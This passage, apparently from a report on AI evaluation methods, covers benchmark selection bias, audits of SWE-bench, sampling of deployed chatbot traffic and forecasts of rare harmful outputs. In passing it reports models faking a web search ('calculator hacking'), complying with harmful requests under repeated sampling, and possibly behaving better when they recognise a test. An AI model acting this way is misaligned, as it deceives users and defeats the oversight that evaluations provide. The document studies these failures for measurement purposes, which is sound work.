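METR has since broadened its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one new task, models designed evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

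The longer tasks should make high horizons easier to estimate, although the results will depend on the accuracy of the human time estimates. The open-ended tasks test how models handle work that needs judgement, which long coding tasks could not show, however many were added.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

An audit can have its own selection problem. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500. In each problem, a model must fix a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the fix counts as correct only if it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many of these tests reject good solutions and that the company had stopped publishing scores on the benchmark.

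OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they found. The results, converted from percentages to numbers of problems, were:

| Result | Problems | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
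| Tests check for features that the description omits | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| All faulty problems | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

OpenAI's audit found 82 faulty problems, or 59.4% of the 138 it examined. Applying that rate to the whole benchmark would give 297 faulty problems, but the audit doesn't support that figure because OpenAI examined the problems most likely to be faulty. Models tend to fail tests that reject correct solutions, so looking at failures is an efficient way to find such tests, but it gives no estimate for the other 362 problems.

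Most of those 362 problems probably don't reject correct solutions, since o3 solved them consistently. But some may have weak tests that accept wrong solutions, and others may be unfair yet solvable by a model trained on the missing details. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. If o3 had been trained on similar material, it could have solved some faulty problems consistently, and the audit would have left them out.

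Strictly, then, between 16.4% and 88.8% of the benchmark could be faulty. OpenAI could narrow this range with little work by auditing a random sample of the other 362 problems. If a sample of 60 included 3 faulty problems, the estimate for all 362 would be 18, for a total of about 100, or 20% of the benchmark. If the sample included none, there could still be about 16 faulty problems among the 362, but probably not many more.

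OpenAI also prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the problems or their published solutions, and all three did so for some problems. This shows that each model was trained on part of the benchmark, but not how large a part.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and later audited it too. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, about 30% of the 731 tasks in its public portion had serious faults. That figure describes the whole public portion, and the matching figure for SWE-bench Verified could be lower or higher, so the audits don't show that the replacement has half as many faults as the original.

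### How researchers choose benchmark items

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six major machine learning and language processing conferences. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. They used a language model to reduce these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445.

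The reviewers recorded how the builders of each benchmark chose its items. Many used more than one method:

| Method | What the builders did | Used at all | Only method used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | defined a range of tasks and picked items strategically | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | kept items that met set rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | took data that was easy to get | 27% or 39% | 12.3% |
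| Random | defined a range of tasks and drew items at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

(For convenience sampling, the review gives 27.0% in one place as the total and in another as an addition to the 12.3%.)

The 7.0% comes to about 31 benchmarks. For those, a standard error describes the uncertainty about the whole range of tasks the builders defined, although that range may be narrow. For the others, a standard error is calculated as if the tasks were a random sample, which they are not. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

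Bean and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong with convenience sampling. AIME is a mathematics contest that doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses those questions would not show how a model handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

The review also found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some artificial ones. It counts each published paper once, so a benchmark that every developer reports has the same weight as one that nobody used again. It also omits private test sets and work published elsewhere. Reviewers had to use judgement to assign papers to categories. When two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

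### Comparing benchmarks with occupations

Comparing benchmarks with work in general requires a list of what people do at work, such as the US government's O*NET database. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used O*NET to classify tasks from 43 agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks in total. They used GPT-5 to assign a sample of 10,288 task descriptions to the occupations and work activities each involved.

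Most of the tasks fell under computing and mathematics, occupations that make up 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the classified examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and legal work for 0.3%. Wang and colleagues classify most of the work in these three fields as digital (88% in management, 71% in architecture and engineering, and 70% in legal work), so physical work doesn't explain their low shares. They conclude that benchmark builders favour tasks that are easy to specify and check.

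Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the work domains and 85.4% of the activities, which is consistent with 13 of O*NET's 23 job families and 35 of its 41 general work activities. A category counts as covered if it contains at least one task, which is coverage in the Noah's Ark sense. Reweighting could correct for the small number of management tasks, but not for the job families with no tasks.

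The exact shares are less reliable than the overall pattern. To save money, sampling from each benchmark stopped once new tasks no longer added many new categories. The shopping benchmark WebShop, for example, contributed 300 of its 12,251 tasks. This preserves the range of categories but not their proportions. Classification errors also matter more for small categories. In a check of 90 tasks, GPT-5 and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time. Legal work's 0.3% share is fewer than 60 of 19,179 examples, so a few tasks misclassified as legal could change it a lot, but errors of that size could not explain the dominance of computing.

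*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found benchmarks for only 24 of them. The other 17 were physical or managerial. Wang and colleagues' figure of 35 was higher partly because they included benchmarks for robots and social interaction, but the result also depends on how a match is defined. The *Meta-Benchmarks* mapping lists 21 benchmarks under "Assisting and Caring for Others", but they probably cover little of what a nurse does. Nine are versions of the MMLU exam questions, and another is WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

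Even a relevant benchmark may cover very little of an occupation. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that its score of 0.88 for economists comes from 114 items, which cover 2 of the 10 work activities it considers relevant to the job. If all ten were equally important, the average over the whole job could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.98, depending on the scores for the eight untested activities.

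How much the imbalance matters depends on whether success at coding carries over to other work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it might, because people use software in almost every field. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors account for most differences between models on 133 benchmarks, which also suggests that abilities carry over. But they could only use existing benchmarks. If managing people depends on an ability that no benchmark tests, that ability would not show up as a third factor.

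### Medical studies without patients

In medicine, auditors can ask whether researchers tested a model on information from real patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, used language models to help find and classify 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025:

| Type of evaluation | Studies | Share |
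|---|---|---|
| Simulated situations | 1,857 | 40.3% |
| Exam-style questions | 1,704 | 37.0% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 22.7% |

Only 19 of the studies with real patient data, or 0.4% of the total, were randomised trials that followed patients forward in time. At least a quarter of all the studies had a sample size below 30.

Chen and colleagues also looked at performance, which most content audits do not. Language models outperformed people in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. The 33% is therefore an average over the mix of tasks and opponents that researchers happened to choose. Including more exams or more specialists would have changed it, even with the same models.

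A study that uses real patient data can still be unrepresentative. A hospital might test a model on 50 well-documented cases because those were the easiest to retrieve, even though doctors may most need help with poorly documented ones. An audit that counts studies by type of data would still put this study in the best category.

### Tests that need not resemble use

Many evaluators would reply that a test need not resemble everyday use. A benchmark can isolate one skill or focus on a rare danger. Bean and colleagues recommend good sampling, but they also advise builders to measure only the intended ability. Their example of a skill that can be tested alone is finding a route on a two-dimensional map. They also suggest including items aimed at known weaknesses, such as the same question in several different wordings, which human exams rarely contain.

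The reply is sound for claims about what a system can do. If a model completes a 20-hour programming task without having seen the solution, it can complete at least one such task, however unusual the task was. If a safety test gets a model to give instructions for making a poison, the model has that fault, even if no ordinary user would type the prompt. The reply also holds for comparisons on the isolated skill, such as whether a new version reads maps better than the old one.

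The purpose of METR's tasks also answers part of the criticism based on occupations. METR says it designed its original tasks to capture skills needed for research or software engineering, and that it tends to prioritise evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI. For those purposes, it doesn't matter that computing accounts for only 7.6% of US jobs. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate every job.

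The reply does not apply to claims about how often something happens. One good example is enough to show that a model can complete a 16-hour task, but showing that it completes half of all 16-hour tasks requires a defined population of tasks and a representative sample. The reply also does not apply to claims that a danger is absent, because a model that passes 200 tests for dangerous behaviour may fail the next one, particularly if the testers didn't think of that kind of prompt.

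Narrowing a claim to a single skill makes the target population smaller, but the test questions still have to represent that skill. A set of AIME questions can isolate mathematical reasoning, for example, but it would be a poor test of arithmetic because the contest avoids awkward numbers.

An evaluator can sometimes use outside information to turn a targeted test into an estimate of how often a system fails in ordinary use. Suppose a hospital tests a program on 200 dangerous combinations of drugs, and it misses 10 of them. This 5% miss rate applies only to dangerous combinations, which most prescriptions don't contain. If the hospital's records show that one prescription in 500 contains one, the program should miss a dangerous combination in about one of every 10,000 prescriptions. The estimate holds only if the 200 combinations are typical of the dangerous ones that doctors prescribe, and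 the hospital can check that only against a sample of its own prescriptions.

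## Samples of deployed use

The developer of a system already in use can sample users' real requests instead of guessing what they will ask. The logs also contain the system's answers, so the only new work is grading them. The developer lists every conversation from a given period, selects some at random with known probabilities, and has people or a language model grade the answers. The grades provide an estimate of performance in actual use, with a margin of error due to random sampling.

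Graders often see only the conversations that come to their attention through channels such as user complaints. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week and gives a bad answer in 500 of them. If users complain about 20% of the bad answers and 1% of the good ones, the team receives 100 justified complaints and 95 unjustified ones. A team that grades only these conversations will find that 51% of the answers are bad, while the true rate across all conversations is 5%.

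Counting user reports doesn't give the true rate of policy-violating content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) that people under-report many harms, and that some users don't report forbidden content because they went looking for it. At the image-sharing site Pinterest, where they work, the share of views going to such content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

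Selecting conversations by automatic flags also biases the sample. OpenAI uses AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, and reports that the flagged conversations are roughly twice as likely to contain problems. The problem rate in flagged conversations therefore overstates the rate in all conversations.

When a sample is collected also matters. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked how often ChatGPT misbehaved in various ways. For the median type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system during that time. Even so, someone comparing one week of an old model with one week of a new one could easily mistake this variation for a difference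 between the models.

Privacy rules remove some conversations altogether. The same study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. People may well be more likely to choose a Temporary Chat when they ask about a debt or an illness. Because the excluded conversations could not be selected, neither a larger sample nor reweighting can show how the model handled them.

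### The PRISM experiment

Kawano and colleagues measured the effect of biased selection on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked to language models and rated every response from 1 to 100. The researchers had all 68,371 ratings, so they knew the true averages. They divided the responses into 63 domains, one for each combination of 21 models and three conversation types. Participants usually saw several responses at once and chose one to continue with. They rated the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the rejected ones 54.1.

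The researchers then drew samples in which a rejected response was almost twice as likely to appear as a chosen one, as if graders mostly looked at answers users disliked. They estimated satisfaction in each domain as though the samples were random, and repeated this 100 times. The estimates were too low on average, and larger samples did not reduce the bias. The 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

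A rough calculation from their other figures shows why. Their selection rates imply that participants chose about 39% of the responses, so the true average is about 65 and the biased samples average about 61. The typical error in a domain is 2.5 points with a fair random sample of 10% of the ratings and 1.7 points with 20%. If every domain has a bias of 3.7 points, a 95% interval will contain the true value in about 70% of domains with the 10% sample, but in only about 40% with the 20% sample. Even so, the selection correlation in Meng's identity is only about 0.03 for a sample of 5% of the ratings.

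By the same rough calculation, the difference estimator would reduce the bias only from 3.7 points to about 3. Kawano and colleagues had a small language model, gpt-5-nano, predict every rating. Its predictions differed by only about 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, while the real ratings differed by about 28. The model therefore overrated rejected responses relative to chosen ones by about 23 points. A sample with too many rejected responses overstates how far the predictions exceed the real ratings on average, so the correction lowers the estimate too much.

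In this experiment, weighting the chosen responses more heavily would remove the bias, because the researchers set the selection rates. A developer working from user complaints doesn't know how likely each user was to complain. Kawano and colleagues point out that the developer can't check an assumption about those probabilities from the graded conversations alone.

### Domains with few labels

Their remedy starts with a probability sample. Even a fair sample can leave too few labels in some domains, so they then use small area estimation, which survey statisticians developed to get figures for small groups from large surveys. It combines each domain's own estimate with a prediction from a model that all the domains share:

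estimate = γ × z + (1 − γ) × m

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here z is the domain's own estimate, d is its sampling variance (the square of its standard error), and m is the shared model's prediction for that domain. The variance σ² describes how widely the true domain averages vary around the predictions. A noisy domain has a large d, which makes γ small and moves the final estimate towards m.

Suppose the true averages typically fall within 4 points of the predictions, so σ² is 16. Two domains each have a predicted satisfaction of 65 and an estimate of 50 from their own ratings. The first has many ratings and a standard error of 2, so γ is 16/20 = 0.8 and the combined estimate is 53. The second has few ratings and a standard error of 8, so γ is 16/80 = 0.2 and the combined estimate is 62.

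If the shared model is right, the low ratings in the small domain were mostly due to chance. But suppose satisfaction there really is 50, because those users have a problem unique to them. The combined estimate would then be about 12 points too high on average, and its 95% interval, about 7 points either side, would almost always miss the true value. The domain's own estimate would be very noisy but right on average. Smoothing changes the estimates most in the domains with the least data, where it is also hardest to tell that the shared model is wrong.

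The method worked well on PRISM. These are the typical errors over the 63 domains, in points of satisfaction, when the sample was fair:

| Estimate | 10% of ratings | 20% of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Domain's own ratings | 2.51 | 1.68 |
| Corrected with the AI judge's predictions | 2.42 | 1.62 |
| Corrected with the judge and facts about each response | 2.15 | 1.45 |
| Corrected with both, then smoothed | 1.53 | 1.19 |

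The smoothed estimates from 10% of the ratings were more accurate than the domains' own averages from 20%. In one sample, the 95% intervals in the least precise quarter of domains narrowed from 15 points to 7. Across all domains and samples, about 94% of the smoothed intervals contained the true value.

Part of this success may not carry over to other systems. The facts about each response included whether the participant had chosen it. That is a strong clue to the rating, but many deployed systems don't record it. With the AI judge alone, smoothing left an error of 2.25 points, not much better than the 2.51 without any help.

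The choice of shared model also affected the error. A version that treated related domains as more alike lowered the error from 2.25 to 1.94 when only the judge's predictions were available, but raised it from 1.53 to 1.72 when the facts about each response were available too.

Kawano and colleagues found something similar when they estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of benchmark task, with about 27 answers per type. Pulling every estimate towards a common average only reduced the typical error from 8.2 percentage points to 8.0. Using the past difficulty of each question in both the correction and the shared model reduced it to 6.1. When they instead used the answers of a single older model, the error was 7.1 with a small generalist and 7.5 with a mathematics specialist, although the two predicted phi-4's individual answers about equally well. The specialist was strong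 on the mathematics tasks and weak on those that test following instructions, so its averages predicted phi-4's poorly.

### Daily samples at Pinterest

Dobi and colleagues describe a system that has sampled Pinterest's traffic every day for more than a year. It estimates what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy:

1. Give each item that anyone viewed that day a weight equal to its number of views times a risk score from an existing safety model. Add a small constant to the score so that no item has a zero chance of selection.
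2. Draw between 10,000 and 100,000 items, with chances proportional to the weights.
3. Have a language model label each item according to the written policy.
4. Divide each sampled item's views by its chance of selection. Add up the results for the violating items and divide by the total for all the sampled items.

The risk scores affect only which items the system draws. Compared with drawing by views alone, they increased the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. In a simulation with severely degraded scores, the interval became 63% wider, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise, as with the surrogate in active testing. Raising the scores to the fourth power made the intervals almost three times as wide, because a few items then carried very large weights.

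Errors in the labels can do more harm than the sampling. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the language model catches 90% of it but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views. The measured rate is then 0.19%, nearly twice the true one, and labelling more items won't bring it down. If f is the share of harmless views wrongly flagged and r is the share of violating views caught, a standard correction is

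true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

This gives (0.19 − 0.1) / (90 − 0.1), or 0.1%. To estimate f and r, Pinterest has people check some items from the same random sample, because test cases chosen for convenience could give the wrong error rates for real traffic.

The system can detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy's rate from one week to the next. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders can't check them. Part of the evidence for the method comes from simulations with invented data.

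### No failures in 10,000 tests

Even a large random sample may contain no cases of a rare but serious failure. If a system fails in a share p of its uses, the chance of seeing no failures in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 tests, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. If no failures occur in n tests, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which for 10,000 tests is 300 failures per million uses. Lowering the bound to one per million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

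The bound assumes that the tests are a random sample of real uses and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 600 per million. If someone wrote the prompts for the test, the bound applies to prompts of that kind and not to real use.

A model can also answer the same prompt safely many times and then harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but complied at least once with 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

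Sampling 10,000 answers per prompt takes a lot of compute, so the researchers alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. Suppose a harmful answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance from the real model and a 1 in 10 chance from the altered one. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as 0.001 of an answer, because the real model is a thousand times less likely to produce it. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the real model's rate.

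In their tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. It also gives a probability for only one exact wording of a request, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

A developer who has found no failures may still be able to tell how close the model came to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, use this to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment:

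1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model gives the harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates a score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the line fitted to 1,000 prompts gives a probability of one in a million for the riskiest prompt in 100, and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold increase in prompts divides it by 1.5. Extending the line gives a probability of 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

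Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but understates the total chance of a harmful answer.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, those off by more than a factor of ten were typically wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was still under 2 percentage points. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than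 being too high.

The method assumes that the test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test it on cases where the distributions differ, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times as large as the test sets. A real service may handle billions of prompts, which would require extrapolating much further.

The forecasts did worse in a follow-up paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). On real user prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. Random error in this method usually makes forecasts too high, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

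A forecast based on a test set can be badly wrong when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. For example, suppose one prompt in 5,000 is in a language in which the model's safeguards are weak. A random test set of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of including none of these, and the model's responses to the other prompts may show no sign of the problem. A deployment of a million prompts would include about 200.

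Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until its worst failures follow the forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, retraining reduced the average squared error by a factor of about 60. The large set of training prompts includes the rare kinds, so retraining presumably helps much less with kinds the developer has never collected.

### Tests built from real conversations

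OpenAI's method uses real conversations instead of invented prompts. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another language model checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave once released. After the release, they run the same check on real traffic to measure the forecast's accuracy.

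For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the results from real traffic, but the forecasts used a method changed after the release. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, so even a crude forecast would probably have a high correlation.

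Comparisons with simpler forecasts are more informative. One such forecast uses OpenAI's set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulated conversations predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model was about as accurate as the simulation. The simulation beat that assumption for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It did better among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption for 8 of them.

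The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the test software and the real ChatGPT, not from the choice of conversations. Williams and colleagues estimate that with perfectly matched software, every forecast would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the real rate. A sample can therefore represent users' requests well and still give a bad estimate because the system runs differently during the test.

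Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it classified about 5% of both the real and the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a traditional evaluation would overstate how well it normally behaves.

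Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, so OpenAI repeated its forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share their chats. OpenAI expected these conversations to be out of date and to under-represent sensitive uses. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data, a surprisingly small loss of accuracy.

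Simulating more traffic gives better coverage of undesirable behaviour, as OpenAI writes in a summary of the method, but only for conversations that can enter the sample, which excludes business accounts and Temporary Chats. Very rare failures are also likely to be missed. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

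### Changes after the sample

A sample describes how people used a system at the time it was taken, and a new release can change how they use it. Suppose 10,000 random conversations contain no serious failures, which gives an upper bound of 300 per million on the serious failure rate. The developer then lets the model send emails, and 1% of use moves to this feature, where the model fails seriously one time in ten. The overall rate is now at least 1,000 per million. The original sample was sound, but none of its conversations involved sending emails.

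Williams and colleagues warn that their forecasts may not hold after a large change in what a model can do. Their method also replaces only the next reply in an old conversation, so it doesn't show how users would respond to the new model. If a more persuasive model drew people into longer conversations about their health, for instance, the old conversations wouldn't contain those later messages. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but it could for a model that changes users' behaviour more.

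A coding agent may also make hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files and services that have since changed. OpenAI had a language model imitate the tools and gave it access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network services. Another model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%. The simulated sessions with the aids therefore look realistic, but they may still contain the wrong number of failures.

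Some users also change their behaviour on purpose. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. If someone publishes a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards, thousands of people may use it the next day, and a failure that was one in a million in last month's traffic could become common.

Pinterest's daily samples reveal such changes much sooner than a yearly study would. But the policy, the mix of content and the labelling model can also change. Dobi and colleagues report that for many policies, labelling decisions and shifts in topics cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does. They keep records of each version and relabel older samples so that the results stay comparable. Even daily sampling is slow to detect the rarest problems. If one view in a million goes to a new kind of harmful content, a daily random sample of 50,000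 views will include a case about once every 20 days.

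## Checks for bias and representativeness

Few evaluators can draw a random sample of real use every day. Most have a fixed suite, complete records for some older systems, and little money to collect new data. They can still find many of the errors in a score based on few measurements, starting with checks that cost almost nothing.

### The claim, the list and the selection rule

The evaluator should first write down the target population, the list the sites came from, and the rule for selecting them. For the score of 82%, the target population might be the questions that a company's staff will ask, and the list might be a benchmark of 10,000 questions. The rule might be that a curator chose 100 questions on which twenty older models scored about the same as on all 10,000. These details already reveal two problems: the benchmark has no known connection with the company's work, and a new kind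 of model may score differently on the 100 questions than on the full benchmark.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to acknowledge what they leave out. It also warns that automatic grading can favour what a machine can easily score over what the evaluator wanted to measure. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose adding questions about representativity to the documents that accompany datasets. They argue that if a dataset's makers don't discuss representativity, later users may assume the data are representative.

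*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the broader set of similar questions. Evaluators often use the same number for both, but the two need different margins of error. Suppose a model always answers 150 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly, always fails 30, and has an even chance on each of the other 20. Its expected score is 80%. The standard error of a single run is 1.1 percentage points for benchmark accuracy, because only the 20 variable questions add uncertainty. It rises to 2.8 points for generalized accuracy, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. Running every question ten times would lower the first standard error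 to 0.4 points but the second only to 2.6.

Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST also shows how to narrow the wider interval for generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, much as item response theory does. This method requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

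Neither interval accounts for selection bias. The wider one treats the benchmark's questions as a sample of all similar questions, so if the builders preferred questions that were easy to mark, it will be centred on the wrong value. Readers can spot this risk if the selection rule is written down, but they can't tell from the rule how large the error is.

### Selected and unselected sites

The next check compares the 100 selected questions with the other 9,900 on every known feature, such as topic, length and difficulty. Suppose 30% of the benchmark's questions involve long documents but only 12 of the selected ones do. A random draw would include about 30, with a standard error of 4.6, so the shortfall is very unlikely to be due to chance. If a model gets 86% of the short questions and 60% of the long ones right, it will score about 83% on the selected questions and 78% on the full benchmark.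 Reweighting the two groups corrects the error, but 30% of the new estimate then depends on 12 questions.

To check whether a subset is as difficult as the full benchmark, it is better to use older models' pass rates than the question writers' own difficulty labels. NIST estimated how hard the science questions in GPQA-Diamond were for 22 language models, and its estimates were only weakly related to the writers' labels. Chemistry questions were particularly hard, so a subset with too few of them could be too easy even if it matched the benchmark's mix of difficulty labels exactly.

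An evaluator who compares 20 features should expect about one to differ "significantly" even in a random sample. Combinations of features are harder to check. Four topics, three lengths and three levels of difficulty make 36 combinations, so the 100 questions provide fewer than three per combination on average. The feature that matters may also be missing from the records. The Italian districts, for example, matched the country on seven characteristics but differed on others. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard point out that it is easier to show that a sample is unrepresentative than to prove that it is representative.

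### Agreement between two scores

If older systems have complete records, the evaluator can compare their scores on the suite with their full scores. Most studies report a correlation, which Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, argued is the wrong statistic for this purpose. Their alternative has three steps:

1. For each system, subtract one score from the other, and plot the difference against the average of the two.
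2. Calculate the mean difference d, which estimates the bias, and the standard deviation of the differences, s.
3. Report the range from d − 2s to d + 2s, called the limits of agreement. About 95% of differences should fall inside it if they are roughly normally distributed and don't change with the size of the score.

The table applies this to three possible subsets and four models. (Four is far too few for a real analysis.)

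| | Full score | Constant error | Stretched scale | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 60 | 45 | 53 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 57 |
| Model 3 | 70 | 80 | 75 | 73 |
| Model 4 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 77 |
| Correlation with full score | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Mean difference | | +10 | +2.5 | 0 |
| Limits of agreement | | +10 to +10 | −10.4 to +15.4 | −6.9 to +6.9 |

The subset with a constant error correlates perfectly with the full score, yet every result is 10 points too high. The stretched subset also correlates perfectly, but its results range from 5 points too low for the weakest model to 10 points too high for the strongest. A plot of the differences between the subset and full scores would show this slope. An evaluator could correct either pattern with a formula, as long as the pattern also holds for the next model. The subset with scattered errors has the smallest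 error on average, but no formula will remove those errors.

Bland and Altman illustrated the method by measuring how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large and a small version of the same meter. The correlation was 0.94, but the limits of agreement ran from −80 to +76 litres per minute, far too wide for clinical use. The correlation was only 0.88 for people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for those above, although the meters can't agree worse in both halves of the range than they do overall. A wide range of people raises the correlation without improving the measurement, and so does a wide range of models on a leaderboard.

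The method has become standard in medicine. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found that 85% of agreement studies used it.

Some disagreement between methods arises because each method gives different results when repeated. Bland and Altman took every reading twice, and their figures imply that this variation accounts for about 40% of the variance between the two meters. Language models' answers also vary between runs, more on some tasks than others. The models NIST tested averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logical fallacies, but they answered individual table questions more consistently. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the variation in the fallacy score more.

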